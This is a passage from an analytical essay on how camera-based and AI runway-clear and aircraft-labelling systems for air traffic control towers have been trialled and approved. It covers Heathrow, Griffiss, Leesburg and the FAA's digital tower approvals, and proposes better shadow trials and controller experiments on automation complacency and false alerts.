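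It isn't clear whether "study" meant training, testing or both. Searidge's head of innovation, Marco Rueckert, told Avionics International that engineers had trained the network on archived video from the same airfield cameras. If some of the 50,000 arrivals were used for training, the test was smaller than that number suggests.

Andy Taylor of NATS said his team had analysed more than 40,000 arrivals on Heathrow's northern runway by March 2020. The original 50,000 may have included both runways, so the lower figure isn't necessarily a shortfall. Taylor called the results "good", but no published account of the trial, including his, gives an error rate or the number of landings that took place while the tower was in cloud. Without an error count, nobody outside the project can calculate even the simple statistical bound that 40,000 landings would allow.

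The Avionics International article also leaves some doubt about whether controllers on duty could see the output. It describes controllers receiving alerts and giving Searidge's engineers feedback on the display. Taylor says in it that pilots hear the same instructions whether or not Aimee is in use. This is compatible with shadow mode if the controllers who watched the display weren't handling the traffic. If they were, some may have cleared aircraft earlier or later than they otherwise would have, and the trial would not be a clean comparison between the software and the ordinary procedure.

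### From low cloud to fog

Taylor's next step was to test Aimee under low-visibility procedures, which is a harder problem than a tower in cloud. Good results in one condition don't show that Aimee will work in the other.

In fog, pilots land using the instrument landing system. Its localizer is a radio beam that shows them whether they are left or right of the runway's centreline. A large aircraft near the beam can distort it, so controllers have to keep a wider area clear than the runway itself. An alert that appears when an aircraft leaves the runway strip could therefore come too early. The developer would have to move the line that triggers the alert and retest the software there.

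The cameras also see much less in fog. Taylor wanted to know whether the system works when the runway visual range, the distance at which a pilot can see the runway's lights or markings, is below 1,800 feet (about 550 metres). His ideal was for it to work down to 75 metres. By Koschmieder's law, an aircraft 200 metres from a camera retains about 34% of its contrast when visibility is 550 metres, but only 0.03% when visibility is 75 metres. In the thicker fog, the camera would have to be within 75 metres of the aircraft for 5% of the contrast to remain. These estimates are optimistic because they treat runway visual range as the visibility of an unlit aircraft, and runway lights can be seen from farther away in fog than an unlit fuselage can.

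A system could pass every test in low cloud, with clear air between its cameras and the runway, and still be useless in thick fog. It might also work well in moderate fog, which would be valuable. NATS would need a separate result for each range of visibility to know the visibility below which to stop using it.

### What Heathrow did not test, and what came later

The task at Heathrow was to tell whether a landed aircraft had left the runway. Software can do this perfectly without knowing which flight the aircraft is operating, so even 40,000 correct runway-clear reports would not be evidence that it can identify aircraft. Avionics International mentions an aircraft label on the display, but not where the name came from or how often it was right. The name could have come from flight data, since Computer Weekly's *NATS trials AI at Heathrow to cut delays* lists flight and surveillance data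 processing as one of Aimee's four functions, beside computer vision, language processing and weather. However, Avionics International reports that Heathrow was using Aimee only to find patterns in video.

In March 2020, NATS still planned to submit its analysis to the CAA later that year. Public accounts of the trial don't show whether the CAA received it, whether it approved or rejected Aimee, or whether controllers ever used the tool to clear real landings. The pandemic emptied Heathrow that spring and may have made the work less urgent, though this is speculation.

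Two later articles make the history of testing look longer than it is. In 2024, Airways described the software as "currently being tested", with 20 cameras and 50,000 aircraft. Travel Tomorrow reported a "new trial" running until March 2025. That article has the same cameras, number of aircraft and quotations from Taylor as the 2019 announcement, but adds a year to the original "March". A subheading also wrongly describes the 50,000 arrivals as take-offs. Neither article gives a result or is good evidence of a second trial.

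Airways describes a separate project at Heathrow, a new back-up control room from which controllers could handle 70% of normal traffic if they lost the main tower. A later phase is to add panoramic screens with live video. These would give controllers a camera view, which is different from software that reports that a runway is clear.

### A detector that fell short at Griffiss

A smaller American trial is more informative than Heathrow's because its developers published what went wrong. In the summer of 2024, the Ohio company Lighthouse Avionics tested its "Virtual Control Tower" at Griffiss International Airport in New York State, with FAA funding. The system is mainly meant to keep drones away from other aircraft, but it uses cameras to find aircraft near an airport, as a system for tower controllers would have to do.

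*Low-Altitude Low-Cost Networkable Virtual Control Tower with Localized Sensor Systems*, by Bair, Adelmann and colleagues, describes three units that recorded passing traffic from June to August, each with 42 fixed cameras and one steerable camera. The team had planned to detect and track aircraft with software and compare the results with the aircraft's ADS-B broadcast positions. The detector wasn't reliable enough for this because it had trouble with small and distant objects, changing conditions, and objects close together.

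The team therefore had people label the aircraft by hand. A program used ADS-B to show them where in the picture an aircraft should be, and they marked its centre or noted that they couldn't see it. The data covered about ten hours and included 25 flights by 11 aircraft.

Bair and colleagues then ran their detectors on the images that people had marked. The larger of two neural networks drew a box in the right place for 64% of the crewed aircraft, and the smaller one for 51%. Detection was worse within one kilometre of the cameras than somewhat farther out, even though aircraft look bigger up close. The team thinks this is probably because the training images included few aircraft below the horizon, where they appear when approaching a runway. This weakness is especially serious for a control tower, because controllers there need to see aircraft near the runway.

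The check on false alarms was also lenient. The team raised the confidence cut-off until no image in its samples contained more than one false box, settling on 0.05. A detector that drew one false box in every image would have passed. With 42 cameras and three updates a second, a single unit could then produce 126 false boxes a second. The actual rate may have been far lower, but this check didn't measure it. The project's target was fewer than 0.3 false tracks an hour per square mile.

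The hand-marked points did allow the team to test the camera geometry. When two or more units recorded the same aircraft, the team calculated its position from its direction from each unit, and its speed from successive positions. The aviation standard the team used requires 95% of reports to be within set error limits, which for position is 175 metres horizontally.

| Distance from the cameras | Horizontal position meets the standard | Horizontal speed meets the standard | Vertical speed meets the standard |
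|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1.5 km | 100% | 94.2% | 0% |
| 1.5–3 km | 98.9% | 84.1% | 0.5% |
| 3–4.5 km | 99.0% | 65.9% | 0% |
| 4.5–6 km | 98.3% | 73.8% | 6.7% |
| 6–7.5 km | 97.8% | 66.9% | 1.8% |
| 7.5–9 km | 34.2% | 10.8% | 0% |

The system meets the accuracy requirement for position out to 7.5 kilometres, but it doesn't meet the requirement for speed at any distance, in this table or farther out. Yet the report concludes that the system met the required accuracy "for both position and velocity", which will mislead anyone who reads only the conclusion.

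Even the position figures overstate the system's accuracy. The team had used the same ADS-B data to correct the cameras' aim. It then removed extreme errors, assuming that somebody had marked the wrong object, and removed cases where the aircraft was nearly in line with the camera units. These steps are reasonable in development, but the resulting figures describe how well carefully aligned cameras perform when a human finds the aircraft.

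ADS-B also limited what the trial could measure. At the signal quality the team mostly used, the reported height could be off by as much as 112 metres, which is too imprecise to check a 10-metre target for small drones. More importantly, people looked only for aircraft that ADS-B had already located. The best reason for a tower to have cameras is to detect aircraft without a working transponder, but one could have flown past all three units without entering the data.

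The team did not train the detectors on the Griffiss video and adjusted only the confidence cut-off, so this was a fair test at an unfamiliar airport. The detectors had difficulty telling aircraft from drones and birds, and the trial did not test whether they could identify individual flights.

### Leesburg's approved picture and unapproved equipment

In a service that began in 2018, controllers at Leesburg Executive Airport in Virginia went beyond shadow mode and directed real traffic using camera images supplied by Saab. *FAA: Remote Tower at Leesburg 'Operationally Viable'* (2021), from the trade magazine Aviation International News, reports that controllers safely handled more than 75,000 take-offs, landings and other operations after the FAA authorised an initial operational phase in 2019.

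In September 2021, the FAA declared the system "operationally viable". According to the decision, as quoted in a letter from the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2023), the system had met all its safety targets after more than a dozen safety assessments. This is better evidence for the camera picture than a shadow trial could be, because controllers acted on the picture for years.

The FAA memorandum *Operational Viability Decision for Saab, Inc., Remote Tower System* (Vincent) limits the decision to the configuration evaluated at Leesburg and states that it doesn't imply type certification. The FAA bases such decisions on its *Operational Visual Requirements*, which covers what controllers need to see but not technical standards for the equipment. The FAA had accepted that controllers could do their work with this picture at Leesburg, but had not approved the design for use at other airports.

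Saab never obtained that second approval, which the FAA calls system design approval. The company told the agency that it had worked on the Leesburg project for eight years and on design approval for the last two (Saab, 2023). According to a timeline from the Town of Leesburg, Saab stopped pursuing certification of the existing system on 7 February 2023 because of criteria that the FAA had introduced in 2021. Two weeks later, the FAA told the town that it would end the programme. *Remote tower at Leesburg Executive set to close*, from an American pilots' association (AOPA), explains that the system was much older than the new requirements but had to go through the process as if it were new. A mobile tower took over on 22 June 2023 (AIN, *Virginia's Leesburg Moving On from Its Remote Air Traffic Control Tower*, 2023).

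Leesburg's remote tower didn't win FAA approval, but it is misleading to cite it as a technology that failed its test, because none of these accounts describes a failed test. It would be just as misleading to cite the 75,000 operations in support of automatic identification, because the FAA's decision was about a picture that people looked at. The record from February 2022 onward also doesn't show how well the cameras worked on their own, because the controllers had a radar display in the remote tower centre, for which the FAA had paid $1 million.

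### Bartow and Kenai

After Leesburg, the FAA changed how it approves remote tower systems. According to FAA's *Remote Tower Industry Awareness Briefing* (2023), the original strategy was to evaluate one system at one site and tie each approval to the local layout. The new plan was to set minimum standards, approve designs and keep a list of approved systems for airports to choose from. Manufacturers submit designs, which the agency evaluates at its technical centre in Atlantic City, according to FAA's *Digital Tower (DT) Systems*.

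In August 2025, AIN's *FAA Tests While Winter Haven Preps Remote Tower* reported that the FAA had selected a system from RTX and the Austrian company Frequentis for full evaluation but hadn't yet approved any design. The first approval came in September 2026. AVweb's *Digital Towers Operational at Two Airports* reports that it was for Frequentis's smartVISION system and initially covers single-runway airports in Class D airspace, the kind that surrounds smaller American airports with a tower. In November, the FAA announced that digital towers were operating at Bartow in Florida and Kenai in Alaska. AIN's *First Digital Towers in U.S. Now Online, More Approved* (2026) lists five more airports where the FAA plans to install them.

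The FAA has approved a digital tower system, but published descriptions do not establish that the approval covers automatic identification from camera images. AVweb lists identification tags among the features that digital towers can include, and AviationPros' *FAA Deploys First Digital Air Traffic Control Towers at U.S. Airports* mentions "aircraft identification tools". Neither explains where the names on the tags come from or how anyone tested them. The names may come from transponders rather than image recognition. In the German press release *FAA-Genehmigung für den Digital-Tower-Betrieb* (2026), Frequentis says the approval confirms that the system meets all FAA requirements for safety, human factors, and visual and technical performance.

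The FAA published a draft of those requirements in June 2024, and the final criteria may differ. In the draft, a controller "identifies" an object by making out enough of its features on the screen, such as an aircraft's tail number, to tell it from others of its kind. The manufacturer states the distance at which this is possible in clear daylight. The draft doesn't cover connections to radar or transponders, and it makes boxes and tracking optional, so a system could meet every requirement without any software that recognises aircraft.

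The European standard, EUROCAE's *Minimum Aviation System Performance Standard for Remote Tower Optical Systems* (2023), similarly covers the optical system and treats visual tracking as an optional addition. On either continent, a buyer told that a digital tower is approved should ask whether the approval covers the labels and ask to see the test.

RTTNews' *FAA Deploys First Digital Air Traffic Control Towers In Florida And Alaska* (2026) reports the FAA's statement that years of testing had ensured "safety, accuracy and reliability", but gives no figures. Even excellent figures from Bartow or Kenai would be of limited use to a large hub, where several aircraft of the same type and airline may be taxiing at once.

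### Plans at busier airports

Publicity overstates the evidence from busier airports. NATS said in its Heathrow announcement that it was working with Searidge on a "smart tower" prototype at Singapore's Changi Airport, with operational trials due to start in late January 2019. A year later, Rueckert mentioned an agreement with Singapore's aviation authority to use Aimee on surveillance data, which is a different input from video. The Reason Foundation's *Advancing remote air traffic control tower deployment in the United States* advises FAA staff to look at simulations of planned digital towers at Singapore and at Al Maktoum airport in Dubai. These are plans and simulations, and an announced start date doesn't show that a trial took place or what its results were. Bingol and colleagues used recorded video of the Hong Kong apron, so their work wasn't a live trial either.

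London City, a fairly busy airport, is controlled using cameras. Airways reports that controllers at Swanwick, 115 kilometres away, handled every flight on the 2021 summer schedule, after live trials during the Covid lockdown. Lockdown was a safe time to introduce a new system, but the light traffic also made the trials an easy test. London City's experience is evidence that controllers can work from a camera view, but it doesn't measure how well software can identify the aircraft in that view.

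### How to run a shadow trial

The gaps in these trials suggest how to design a better one. Suppose an airport wants to test both runway-clear reports and call-sign labels. Before the trial starts, the airport, the developer and the regulator agree in writing what counts as an error, how many errors of each kind are acceptable, how many landings they need in each type of weather, and when the trial will end. Without an agreed end point, the developer could stop after a good month, or continue after a bad one until the errors look rare. If the pass mark is published, readers will also know what a word like "good" means in the results.

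The developer then freezes the software, including the confidence cut-offs and camera settings. If a serious fault forces a repair, shadow mode lets the old and new versions run side by side on the same video, each with its own count, without disturbing anyone.

The trial could use separate cameras close to the runway exits and registrations read at the gate as independent ground truth. All the clocks must be synchronized. The FAA's draft requires recorders to time-stamp everything on the controllers' screens, including overlays, to within 0.01 seconds, which is more than precise enough for the trial. But it requires only that they keep the data for 45 days, so a longer trial needs its own archive.

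For each landing, reviewers can then calculate a timing error:

timing error = time of the runway-clear report − time when the tail left the protected area

A positive error means the report came late, which wastes time, and a negative error means it came early, which is dangerous. The average error is nearly useless because early and late reports cancel out. If half came four seconds early and half four seconds late, the average would be zero. The published results should show the full distribution of errors, including the most negative one.

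A trial should last at least a year, to include low winter sun, summer haze, autumn fog and any snow the airport gets. Heathrow originally planned a trial from January to March, which would have covered only one season. Even a year may be too short for rare weather. If the tower is in cloud on about twelve days a year, the airport may need several years to collect data on enough separate days. The trial should therefore end when it has enough days in each condition, not on a fixed date.

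Reviewers examine every case in which the system and the ground truth disagree. They also check a random sample of the cases in which the two agree, since both can be wrong. If two reviewers search the same video independently, the overlap between their findings gives an estimate of how many errors both of them missed:

estimated total errors = (found by A × found by B) / found by both

Suppose reviewer A finds eight early reports and reviewer B finds six, with four in common. The estimated total is 8 × 6 / 4, or 12. Together they find ten, so both probably miss about two. The estimate assumes that the reviewers miss errors independently, but an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other, so the true total is likely higher.

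The trial should also score the existing procedure on the same landings, because the airport needs to know whether the software does better than what controllers have now. Only landings where one is right and the other is wrong help show which is better. Suppose the radar procedure gives a false "clear" on nine landings that the software gets right, and the software gives one on two landings that the radar procedure gets right. If the two were equally good, a split at least this uneven would still occur by chance about 7% of the time. The result is encouraging for the software, but too weak to justify changing the procedure.

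Finally, the controllers on duty must not be able to see the output, which could be shown on a screen in another room, for example. If the software detects a truck on the runway that the controllers have missed, anyone watching that screen has an ethical duty to warn them. The trial therefore needs a rule for warning the tower and recording each case.

### What shadow mode cannot show

Even a trial that follows all of this has a basic limitation, since nobody acts on the output. Roughly, the danger from false "clear" reports depends on three quantities:

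dangerous landings = false "clear" reports × share that controllers accept × share with the next aircraft close enough to matter

A shadow trial can measure how often the software gives false reports, but not how often controllers would catch them, because controllers in the trial never receive the reports. If the software gives ten false reports a year, it matters a great deal whether controllers would catch nine of them or one. Reviewers who examine an error afterwards may overestimate how easily a busy controller would have noticed it, because they already know it is an error.

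The third quantity changes once the tool is in use. During a trial in low cloud, controllers still leave the wide gaps the present procedure requires, so the software never handles the closely spaced landings it is supposed to make possible. A report that comes 15 seconds late may cause no trouble when landings are 112 seconds apart, but at 90 seconds it could force the next pilot to break off the landing. An early report is also more dangerous when the next aircraft is closer.

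A shadow trial doesn't test recovery from a failure either. If the software stops working on a foggy morning when controllers are using it to run tighter spacing, they have to widen the gaps between aircraft already on approach. In a shadow trial, the same failure is logged, but controllers don't have to respond because they aren't using the software.

An airport can reduce these risks by introducing the tool in stages. Controllers could first see the reports while keeping the old spacing between aircraft and using radar as their main source. The airport could then reduce the spacing by a few seconds at a time, and increase it again if problems appear. This is slow, and at first it adds none of the capacity that justified buying the system. Controllers in the early stages will also know the tool is new and others are watching, so they may check it more carefully than they will later.

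## Experiments with controllers using automated aids

Researchers can count a system's errors in a shadow trial, but they need human-in-the-loop simulations to see what controllers would do about them. In these simulations, real controllers handle simulated traffic with the tool under test. Researchers can plant an error at a chosen moment without endangering anyone, then run the same traffic without the tool. The simulations should test whether a controller with the tool does better than the controller alone or the tool alone, including when the tool is wrong.

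### An imperfect aid for radar controllers

*Automation in Future Air Traffic Management* (Metzger and Parasuraman, 2005) reports two experiments with experienced, fully qualified controllers in a simulation of Free Flight, a proposed arrangement in which pilots and controllers share decisions. An automated aid helped the controllers with conflicts, which are pairs of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other.

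In the first experiment, the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload with it. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

The second result concerns a single conflict, so it says little about how much harm an average error does. It is still enough to reject the comfortable assumption that a controller with a wrong aid is no worse off than a controller with no aid. Whether an aid is worth having then depends on how often it is wrong:

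net gain = (1 − q) × (gain when the aid is right) − q × (loss when the aid is wrong)

Here *q* is the share of conflicts in which the aid is wrong. In an invented example, controllers find 95% of conflicts without the aid, 99.5% when they have it and it is right, and 60% when they have it and it is wrong. The aid therefore raises detection by 4.5 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 35 when it is wrong, so it helps on average if *q* is below about 11%.

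In a hypothetical example, a controller alone finds 95% of conflicts, the aid alone finds 99%, and the two together find 99.1%, only slightly more than the aid alone. A developer who assumed that the two fail independently would multiply 5% by 1% and claim that together they miss only 0.05%. In the example they miss 0.9%, about 18 times as many, because controllers look less carefully where the aid shows nothing and mishandle a few of its correct warnings. The real figures have to be measured in an experiment.

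### Do false alerts drown out the true ones?

Controllers who receive many false alerts might start to ignore all alerts, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) looked for this effect in real traffic between airports in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*. They used radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five facilities to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path in response, how quickly, and whether the two aircraft ended up too close.

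Overall, 47% of the alerts were false, but facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true alerts, or more losses of separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

This result is reassuring and comes from real work instead of a laboratory, but it is not from a controlled experiment and covers only five facilities. If each facility contributes a single false-alert rate to the comparison, the correlation has to exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant, so a moderate cry-wolf effect could easily go unnoticed. The early responses also suggest that the false alerts did so little damage because controllers who had already seen the conflict on their radar did not need the alert.

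High rates of unnecessary alerts are common. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en-route facilities and 44% in terminal facilities, which handle traffic near airports, were unnecessary. It based these estimates on how long alerts lasted and whether and when controllers responded. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace to be false. One cause was that positions from different sensors did not line up when the system combined them. A system that combines camera and transponder data could have the same fault.

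Two true alerts in 11 months are too few to show whether controllers there would still respond to a true one. The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers about the effects of the false alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* suggests that controllers may also come to disregard other alarms that make the same sound. It also describes how controllers who rely too heavily on an alarm can respond slowly because they are startled when it doesn't behave as they expect.

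*Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007) distinguishes compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, from reliance, which means trusting that all is well when it is silent. False alarms reduce compliance, and misses reduce reliance.

Accepting more false "occupied" reports from a runway-clear system to make false "clear" ones rarer can change how controllers respond to both. A controller who keeps seeing "occupied" when the runway is empty will probably comply with it less, and may eventually override a correct report. The same controller, having never seen a wrong "clear", will rely on that message completely.

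Even a tool that works as designed can change where controllers look. In *The Use of Conflict Detection Tools in Air Traffic Management*, Lundberg, Johansson and colleagues (2014) examined cases from 2011 and 2012 in which aircraft over Sweden came too close although the conflict detection tool had worked properly. They suggest that examining the conflicts the tool lists may leave controllers less time to search for conflicts themselves. Similarly, a tower controller who inspects a flickering box around a parked aircraft has less time to scan the runway.

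### How much of this applies to a tower

All of these studies concern radar work. An en-route controller sees both aircraft on the radar display whether or not an alert appears, and often has a minute or more to act. A tower controller deals with one runway and an aircraft about to touch down on it. In clear weather the tower controller can check an alert by looking out of the window, so the finding by Wickens and colleagues may well hold there. Low cloud blocks that view, which removes the main reason to expect that false alerts will do no harm.

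Metzger and Parasuraman's result probably applies better to towers, because it depends on how people divide their attention and not on the kind of display. The size of the effect does not apply, so a percentage from a radar experiment can't support the safety case for a tower.

### Labels over the outside view

European researchers have tested see-through headsets in towers. The headset draws a label, similar to the camera label, beside each aircraft in the controller's outside view. An early project, RETINA, tried this in a simulated tower for Bologna, an airport with regular fog. CORDIS's *Augmented reality improves air traffic control* reports that the concept and the technology proved viable.

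Santarelli, Bagassi and colleagues, in *Towards a digital control tower*, describe three follow-up exercises:

| | Schiphol | Bologna | Vitoria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | Simulated tower | Simulated tower | Real tower, in shadow mode |
| Controllers | One measured position, with a second controller observing | Five pairs | Four |
| Source of the labels | Simulated airport surveillance | The simulator's own model of the traffic | ADS-B |
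| Main interest | Drawing attention to runway alerts | Labels, hand gestures and safety alerts | Labels and hand gestures |

At Schiphol, the headset showed the airport's existing alerts for runway incursions and for aircraft that break off a landing. An expert judged how well the controllers divided their attention and made decisions. The exercise assessed reaction times through questionnaires and interviews, so it didn't measure how many seconds the headset saved. *Augmented Reality in the Aerodrome Tower*, by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR, calls the concept feasible but says it needs better symbols and timing. NLR also found that labels followed the simulated aircraft without noticeable deviations, but assumes that this may be different in a real tower with less perfect surveillance data.

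The Bologna exercise came closest to a controlled experiment. Each pair, one ground controller and one runway controller, handled seven departures and four arrivals in 40 minutes while visibility gradually fell. They then worked another 40 minutes with labels, under the same visibility conditions and with an equal amount of traffic. Bagassi, Corsi and colleagues (2024) report in *Virtual/augmented reality-based human–machine interface and interaction modes in airport control towers* that the headset helped controllers keep their heads up even in low visibility and react faster in critical situations.

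The run without labels always came first, so practice may explain some of the improvement, though tiredness would have the opposite effect. The sample is also very small. If the labels made no difference, all five controllers in one position would still do better with them by chance about 3% of the time. If five controllers were shown a wrong label and none were fooled, the true share of controllers it would fool could still be as high as 45%.

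The bigger limitation is that the labels were so accurate. One computer model produced both the aircraft and their labels, so a wrong label could appear only if somebody inserted it deliberately. The exercise aimed to show that controllers with labels look down less, react faster, have a lower workload and are more aware of the traffic. It is good evidence that correct labels help, but it was not designed to show what controllers do with a wrong one. The exercise resembles a digital tower more than a conventional one in that the controllers were looking at a projected picture of an airport, although their labels were far better than any camera system is likely to supply.

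The Vitoria headset displayed something close to a runway-clear report. A block over the runway turned red when the runway was occupied and light green when it was not, and a small square showed the same colour wherever the controller looked. The small airport has no surface radar, so the traffic positions came from ADS-B, and the team created traffic by driving a vehicle with a transmitter around the airfield. If a vehicle without a transmitter had been on the runway, the block would presumably have stayed green. The four controllers sat at a spare position while a colleague handled the real traffic, so none of them had to decide whether to rely on the green block.

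According to Bagassi and colleagues, Gürlük and others tested augmented reality in 2018 with tower controllers and simulated traffic, and found that the controllers performed better but were also overconfident, partly because of the headset. If such a tool is never wrong during a trial, the trial will show the better performance but not the harm that overconfidence can cause.

### AIRHILT: a testbed without its controllers so far

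Researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology have built a simulator that could fill some of this gap. *AIRHILT* (Garib, Kambhampaty and colleagues, 2025) describes free software, based on a video game engine, that synchronizes tower and cockpit camera views, radio calls, and ADS-B positions. Researchers can plug in their own vision or speech software and let people play the pilot or controller. Three of the six families of scenarios are set on an airport surface modelled on Washington's Reagan National: two aircraft on one runway, a vehicle on the runway, and wildlife on the runway.

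The team demonstrated AIRHILT with its own warning assistant. Speech software transcribes radio calls, a YOLO network detects aircraft, trucks and birds, and a set of rules compares the results with the ADS-B data. One rule issues a warning if the runway is occupied and an arriving aircraft is eight seconds away or less. In one scenario, a pilot cleared to land on runway 01 reads back "runway 19". The tower answers "roger" and later clears another aircraft to take off from runway 01.

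The published results cover only the two-aircraft family, with ten runs for each type of conflict. On average, the first warning came 7.7 seconds after the conflict began. Vision took 0.4 seconds and speech recognition 5.9. The cameras typically first detected something about 125 metres away, a distance a landing airliner covers in under two seconds.

The preliminary results are timings of the software and don't include counts of missed conflicts or false warnings. Garib and colleagues state that they have not yet run controlled studies with pilots and controllers. They also warn that simulated pictures may not predict how vision software performs on real ones. "Human-in-the-loop" in the paper's title describes what the simulator allows, but a reader could easily mistake it for evidence about controllers. AIRHILT has shown that a team can test such an assistant from end to end, and that this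 one spends most of its running time processing speech.

### Why controllers stop checking

Automation complacency looks more like a reasonable response to rare errors than a moral failing. If one label in 10,000 is wrong and a proper check takes three seconds, a controller spends more than eight hours checking for each error found. That time is taken from watching the runway and listening to pilots. Almost anyone would check less, and telling controllers to stay vigilant won't reduce the time checking takes.

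In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues distinguish two errors that a decision aid can make after a period of working correctly. It can stop giving advice, which a complacent user may not notice. Or it can give wrong advice, which triggers automation bias, the tendency to follow the aid despite conflicting evidence.

A tower controller is more likely to question an aircraft's identity when its label is missing than when the system confidently displays the wrong one. A controller who sees "214" beside an A320 expects flight 214 there, and the usual cues (the right airline's paint, the right type, a pilot answering to the call sign) seem to confirm it. When two aircraft of the same airline have swapped labels, as in the earlier example of two A320s hidden behind a parked 777, none of these cues reveals the error.

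Loss of practice takes longer to have an effect. If low cloud surrounds a tower on twelve days a year, one controller may be on duty for four of them. With a runway-clear tool available on 95% of those days, that controller will use the old procedure in real cloud about once in five years. When that happens, the tool will have just failed and aircraft will already be close together on the approach. Regular simulator practice is the obvious remedy, and an airport should include its cost when it calculates the tool's savings.

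Developers often answer all these concerns by pointing out that the controller makes the final decision, but that helps only if the controller has an independent source to check the report against and enough time to do it. If Heathrow's controllers keep waiting for the radar to confirm each report from the cameras, the gaps between landings in cloud stay as long as before. The tool saves time largely by letting controllers skip that check.

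### A false "clear" with the next arrival a minute away

Suppose the tower is in cloud. A landed A320 has turned off the runway but stopped behind other traffic, with its tail still over the runway. The next aircraft is 60 seconds from the threshold, about 4.2 kilometres away, when the system reports the runway clear. The times below are assumptions meant to be reasonable for an alert controller and crew.

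| Seconds to threshold | What happens |
|---|---|
| 60 | The false "clear" report appears |
| 57 | The controller reads it and glances at the radar, which puts the A320 at the exit but can't place its tail to within a few metres |
| 54 | The controller begins the landing clearance |
| 46 | The pilot finishes reading it back, and the controller turns to a departure |
| 21 | Last moment for the controller to notice that something is wrong |
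| 16 | After five seconds to understand and decide, the controller starts telling the pilot to go around |
| 13 | The instruction ends |
| 10 | The pilot starts to climb, 700 metres from the threshold and about 50 metres up |

Crews can break off a landing later than this, with less margin. On these assumptions, the controller has 25 seconds between the end of the read-back and the last moment to notice. That is plenty of time to look again, but nothing prompts it. The controller has already issued the clearance, the screen still shows "clear", and the radar appears to match. Without a view from the window, the controller could only recheck the same two sources.

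The A320's crew might report that they are stuck, if they realise where their tail is and the frequency is free. The arriving pilot might see the A320. On a standard approach, a pilot who comes out of cloud 60 metres above the ground is about 12 seconds from the threshold, which is two seconds before the time in the last row of the table.

A second automatic warning could help if it used different evidence, such as close-range sensors at the exit. Suppose it took 7.7 seconds, AIRHILT's average. If it started from the end of the read-back, it would sound 38 seconds before the aircraft reached the threshold, which is early enough. But if a truck drove onto the runway 25 seconds before the aircraft reached the threshold, the warning would sound with 17 seconds left, four seconds too late. Even a timely alert helps only if the controller notices it, which did not happen before a 2024 collision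 at Tokyo's Haneda airport.

The timeline also shows why developers should make the system sound an alarm, not merely change a colour on the screen, when it reverses a recent report that a runway is clear. A controller who has already issued the clearance has no reason to be looking at the screen.

### An experiment that could settle it for one tool

An airport could test its own controllers in the same situation. It would need a good tower simulator, the real software with its real delays, and controllers licensed for that tower or a similar one.

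Each controller first works for about a week with a tool that is always right. At 30 landings an hour and four hours a day, the controller sees 600 correct reports in five days. Near the end of the week, without warning, the simulator produces the false "clear" from the timeline. This first failure is the most valuable part of the experiment, and the experimenters can test it only once with each controller, who will be suspicious afterwards. They can then add other errors in varying order: a swapped label, a missing label, a frozen picture, an "occupied" report for an empty runway, and a complete failure of the tool while aircraft are on approach.

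A second group of controllers works without the tool and meets the same A320 with its tail over the runway. This group should use today's wide gaps between landings, and the group with the tool should use the shorter gaps that the airport hopes to introduce, because the airport is choosing between these two arrangements. A third group, with the tool and the wide gaps, would show whether any difference comes from the tool or from the tighter traffic. The experimenters also run the scenarios through the software without a controller, to score the tool alone.

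| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether the controller withholds or cancels the clearance in time | A controller who distrusts everything scores well, so count correct reports refused too |
| Delay | Seconds from the false report to the first corrective word | Leaves out controllers who never notice |
| Gaze | Eye tracking of what the controller looks at before issuing the clearance | People can look at something without taking it in |
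| Workload | Ratings during the work, plus performance on a small extra task | Low workload can mean that the controller has stopped checking |

Gaze is worth measuring because it can reveal a problem before anyone makes a mistake. If controllers looked at the radar before 90% of clearances on the first day and 40% on the fifth, they are dropping the check, even if nobody has missed an error yet. Lundberg and colleagues used eye tracking in the field, so an airport could keep measuring gaze after introducing the tool.

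Recruiting enough controllers is difficult. Suppose 90% of controllers catch the stopped A320 without the tool and 60% catch it with the tool. An experiment would need about 32 controllers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. The Bologna experiment had ten in total. Showing that the tool does no harm takes many more. If the true rate is 90% in both groups, ruling out a drop of more than ten points takes about 112 controllers per group, which is more than most single airports could provide. An experiment of a feasible size can therefore reveal that a tool is dangerous, but finding no difference would not show that the tool is safe.

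Controllers in a simulator also know that nobody can die, and they expect the experimenters to test them. One failure in 600 reports is far more than an airport would accept in service. These conditions probably make controllers more alert than they would be in their third year of using the tool, so if many of them miss the planted error, controllers in a real tower are likely to miss such errors more often.

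### Showing doubt

One remedy is to let the system show when it is unsure, by marking doubtful labels or leaving them off. In a slide deck on automation failures, NASA argues more generally that the more a system automates, the more it helps when it is right and the greater the problems when it fails. NASA raises the possibility that transparency, which supports the user's awareness of the situation, would reduce those problems without giving up the benefits.

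Marking doubtful labels helps controllers spend their few seconds of checking where it is most useful, but it also implies that unmarked labels are correct. Suppose 20 labels in 10,000 are wrong and that controllers, without marks, check 30% of labels and so catch six of the errors. The developer then marks doubtful labels, and controllers check all of those but only 5% of the rest.

If 12 of the 20 wrong labels carry a mark, controllers miss about 8 errors instead of 14, which is a clear improvement. If only four carry one, they miss about 15, and the mark has made matters slightly worse. With these checking rates, the mark has to catch more than about 26% of the wrong labels to do any good:

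break-even share = 1 − (1 − checking rate before) / (1 − checking rate for unmarked labels after)

There are good reasons to doubt that marking uncertain labels would help controllers. Confidence scores rate the box around an aircraft, not the name on its label, and they can be far too high in fog, so many wrong labels might go unmarked. Gürlük and colleagues found overconfidence with ordinary labels, and labels marked as certain might make it worse. The labels that Santarelli and colleagues describe showed call signs, speeds and similar data but no confidence marks, so those trials can't show whether such marks help. An airport could test this for its own tool by adding a group that sees confidence marks to the experiment above.

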